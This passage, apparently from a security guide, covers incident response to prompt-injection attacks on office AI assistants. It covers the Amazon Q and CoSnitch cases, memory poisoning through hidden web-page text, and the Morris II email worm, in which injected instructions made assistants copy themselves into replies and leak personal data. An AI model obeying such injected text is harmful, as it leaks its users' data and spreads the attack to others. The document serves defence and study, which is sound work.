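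Complete logs reduce employees' privacy. Employees ask assistants about illness, leave and disputes with their managers, and a full record stores those questions alongside copies of contracts. It also lets an employer watch staff more closely than security requires. One compromise is to keep identities, tool calls and addresses for a year but full texts for only 30 days, in a separate store that two people must open together. Tool arguments can also contain private details, so access to them should be restricted. The drawback is that an instruction hidden in a contract's appendix may take effect long after someone put it there, when the texts from that time have been deleted.

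### The response, in order

After the Amazon Q incident, AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the hostile code, and released a clean version. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to remove installed copies. An attack on an office assistant takes more work to clean up, because the hostile text may remain in mailboxes, search indexes and the assistant's memory.

1. Stop the assistant's actions. Switch off sending, ordering, browsing and running code, and cancel scheduled jobs and queued messages. Closing the chat isn't enough. CoSnitch's instructions ran to the end even if the victim closed the tab at once.
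2. Revoke the assistant's tokens and any API keys it used, then try each one to confirm that it no longer works.
3. Preserve the records. Copy the logs, the conversation, the hostile email, the saved memories and the current settings before anyone deletes anything.
4. Remove the hostile content from every index. Deleting an email from the mailbox may leave copies in a search index, a cache, a forwarded message or a report the assistant wrote. Repeat the question that retrieved the text, with the assistant's tools still off, to check that it has gone.
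5. Clear stored memory for every user whose assistant read the text.
6. Find out what the assistant read and sent.
7. Replace every password, key or login code among the documents it read.
8. Retest with the original attack and new versions of it, several times each. Restore reading first, and sending and ordering later.

The first step is to stop the assistant and revoke its tokens, because data may still be leaving. While one person revokes the tokens, a second can start preserving records, which has to happen before anything is deleted.

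The size of the loss is often the hardest thing to establish. If U is the set of documents the tokens could open, R the set the assistant read during the attack, and S the set whose contents it sent out, then

S ⊆ R ⊆ U

Records of access token use show which documents the assistant read. It's harder to tell which of them it sent out, because it may have encoded or paraphrased the contents, so it's safer to treat everything it read as exposed. A company without such records has to assume that everything the user's account could open was exposed. For a buyer whose account can open 6,000 contracts, that could mean warning hundreds of suppliers instead of one. If the documents contain personal data, the company may also have to notify a regulator, as the Spanish company did.

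### Memory that survives a password change

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Memory poisoning is the insertion of an attacker's instruction or false claim into this saved memory. In CoSnitch, the victim asked Copilot to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page made the model save the attacker's instruction while still returning a normal summary. In one demonstration, the saved entry made Copilot's output describe a known software flaw as posing no risk.

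Changing the password, ending all sessions and re-enrolling the device didn't remove the instruction stored in Copilot's memory. Those steps deal with stolen credentials, but the instruction was saved in the victim's own account. Varonis found no log entry that security software would flag, so the only trace was on the page where Copilot lists its memories. United Nations University describes manual review and reset as the only reliable remedy. Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026, but a patch that blocks new entries doesn't necessarily delete old ones.

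This problem has also affected enterprise assistants. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that combined persistent memory with data theft. Microsoft has since patched it.

In Microsoft 365 Copilot, users can see and delete saved memories in the personalisation settings, but a malicious memory is hard to recognise. An entry such as "prefers the bracket supplier's quotes" looks like something the buyer might have said, yet it could influence every comparison the assistant makes. After an attack, it's simpler to save a copy of all the entries for investigators, delete them, and let her restore the ones she needs.

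Microsoft has also published queries for finding links designed to plant memories in AI assistants. They search emails, Teams messages and clicked links for AI assistant URLs containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". These queries would miss CoSnitch's web page because the instruction was in the page, not the link.

### Text that copies itself

Hostile text can also return after a clean-up if it spreads from one assistant to another. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrated this spread in an experiment called Morris II, using email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when drafting replies. Instructions in a hostile email made the model copy them into its reply, which carried them to the next person, whose assistant stored them in turn. The instructions could also make the assistant include personal data in the reply.

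The experiment took place on the researchers' own test systems with models that are now old, so it doesn't show how far such text would spread today. It does show what determines the spread. Suppose an assistant sends *n* replies before someone removes the hostile email, each reply has a chance *c* of containing a copy, and each copy has a chance *r* of taking hold in another assistant. The average number of new assistants affected is

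R₀ = n × c × r

With 200 replies, a 2 percent chance that each reply copies the text and a 20 percent chance that a copy takes hold, R₀ is 0.8 and the text tends to die out. If copying is twice as likely, R₀ is 1.6 and the text tends to spread. Finding the email in half the time then halves the number of replies, *n*, and brings R₀ back to 0.8.

If the company cleans one mailbox at a time, a colleague's assistant can send the injected text back to a mailbox that has already been cleaned. The company should therefore stop all its assistants from sending email, search every mailbox (including sent messages) for the text, and only then let them send again.

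### What vendors disclose, and what customers can't check

A CVE identifier, which is a flaw's number in the public catalogue, is most useful for software that customers install themselves. For example, in response to CVE-2025-8217, a company could search its computers for version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension, and AWS published a digital fingerprint of the file to help identify it.

When a flaw is on the vendor's servers, customers have no vulnerable software version to search for. The vendor fixes it without their help, but they can't see when the fix reached their account or whether anyone exploited the flaw before then. United Nations University reports that Microsoft disclosed CoSnitch as CVE-2026-24301 on the day it released the patch, about eight months after Varonis had reported it. The ReLeak fixes also took weeks or months. Vendors have good reason to keep quiet until a fix is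 ready, since publishing earlier would help attackers. But a customer checking for signs of CoSnitch after disclosure needs records from all eight months. Microsoft's search tool covers at most 30 days of raw data, so only a company that had already been saving its records elsewhere could check the rest.

Some flaws never get a CVE identifier. According to The Next Web, the vendors paid rewards for the Comment and Control flaws but assigned no CVEs. Teams often tie a workflow to a particular version of an agent so that updates don't break it. If that version has a flaw without a CVE, a scanner that checks software against the public catalogue won't flag it.

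Vendors can help customers assess their exposure by stating the conditions an attack requires. In October 2025, AWS's bulletin *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) addressed prompt injection flaws in AWS's coding tools that a security blog had described. It explains that an attack needs an open chat session and deliberate access to a malicious file, using commands that could run without the user's confirmation. A customer can compare those conditions with how its own programmers work.

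An advisory for one flaw also gives customers little information about the next. Google writes that indirect injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". Customers can't inspect a vendor's servers to see whether a fix covers similar attacks or only the reported one.

After a disclosure, a customer should ask the vendor when the flaw first existed, when the fix reached its account, and whether the vendor searched that account's records for signs of an attack. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, but only the vendor could search most accounts. The same limit applies to Cato's statement about ReLeak. If the vendor can't answer, the customer can at least replace the passwords and keys the assistant can reach and delete its saved memories, though these steps can't undo a leak of information such as a contract price, which a competitor may already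 know.
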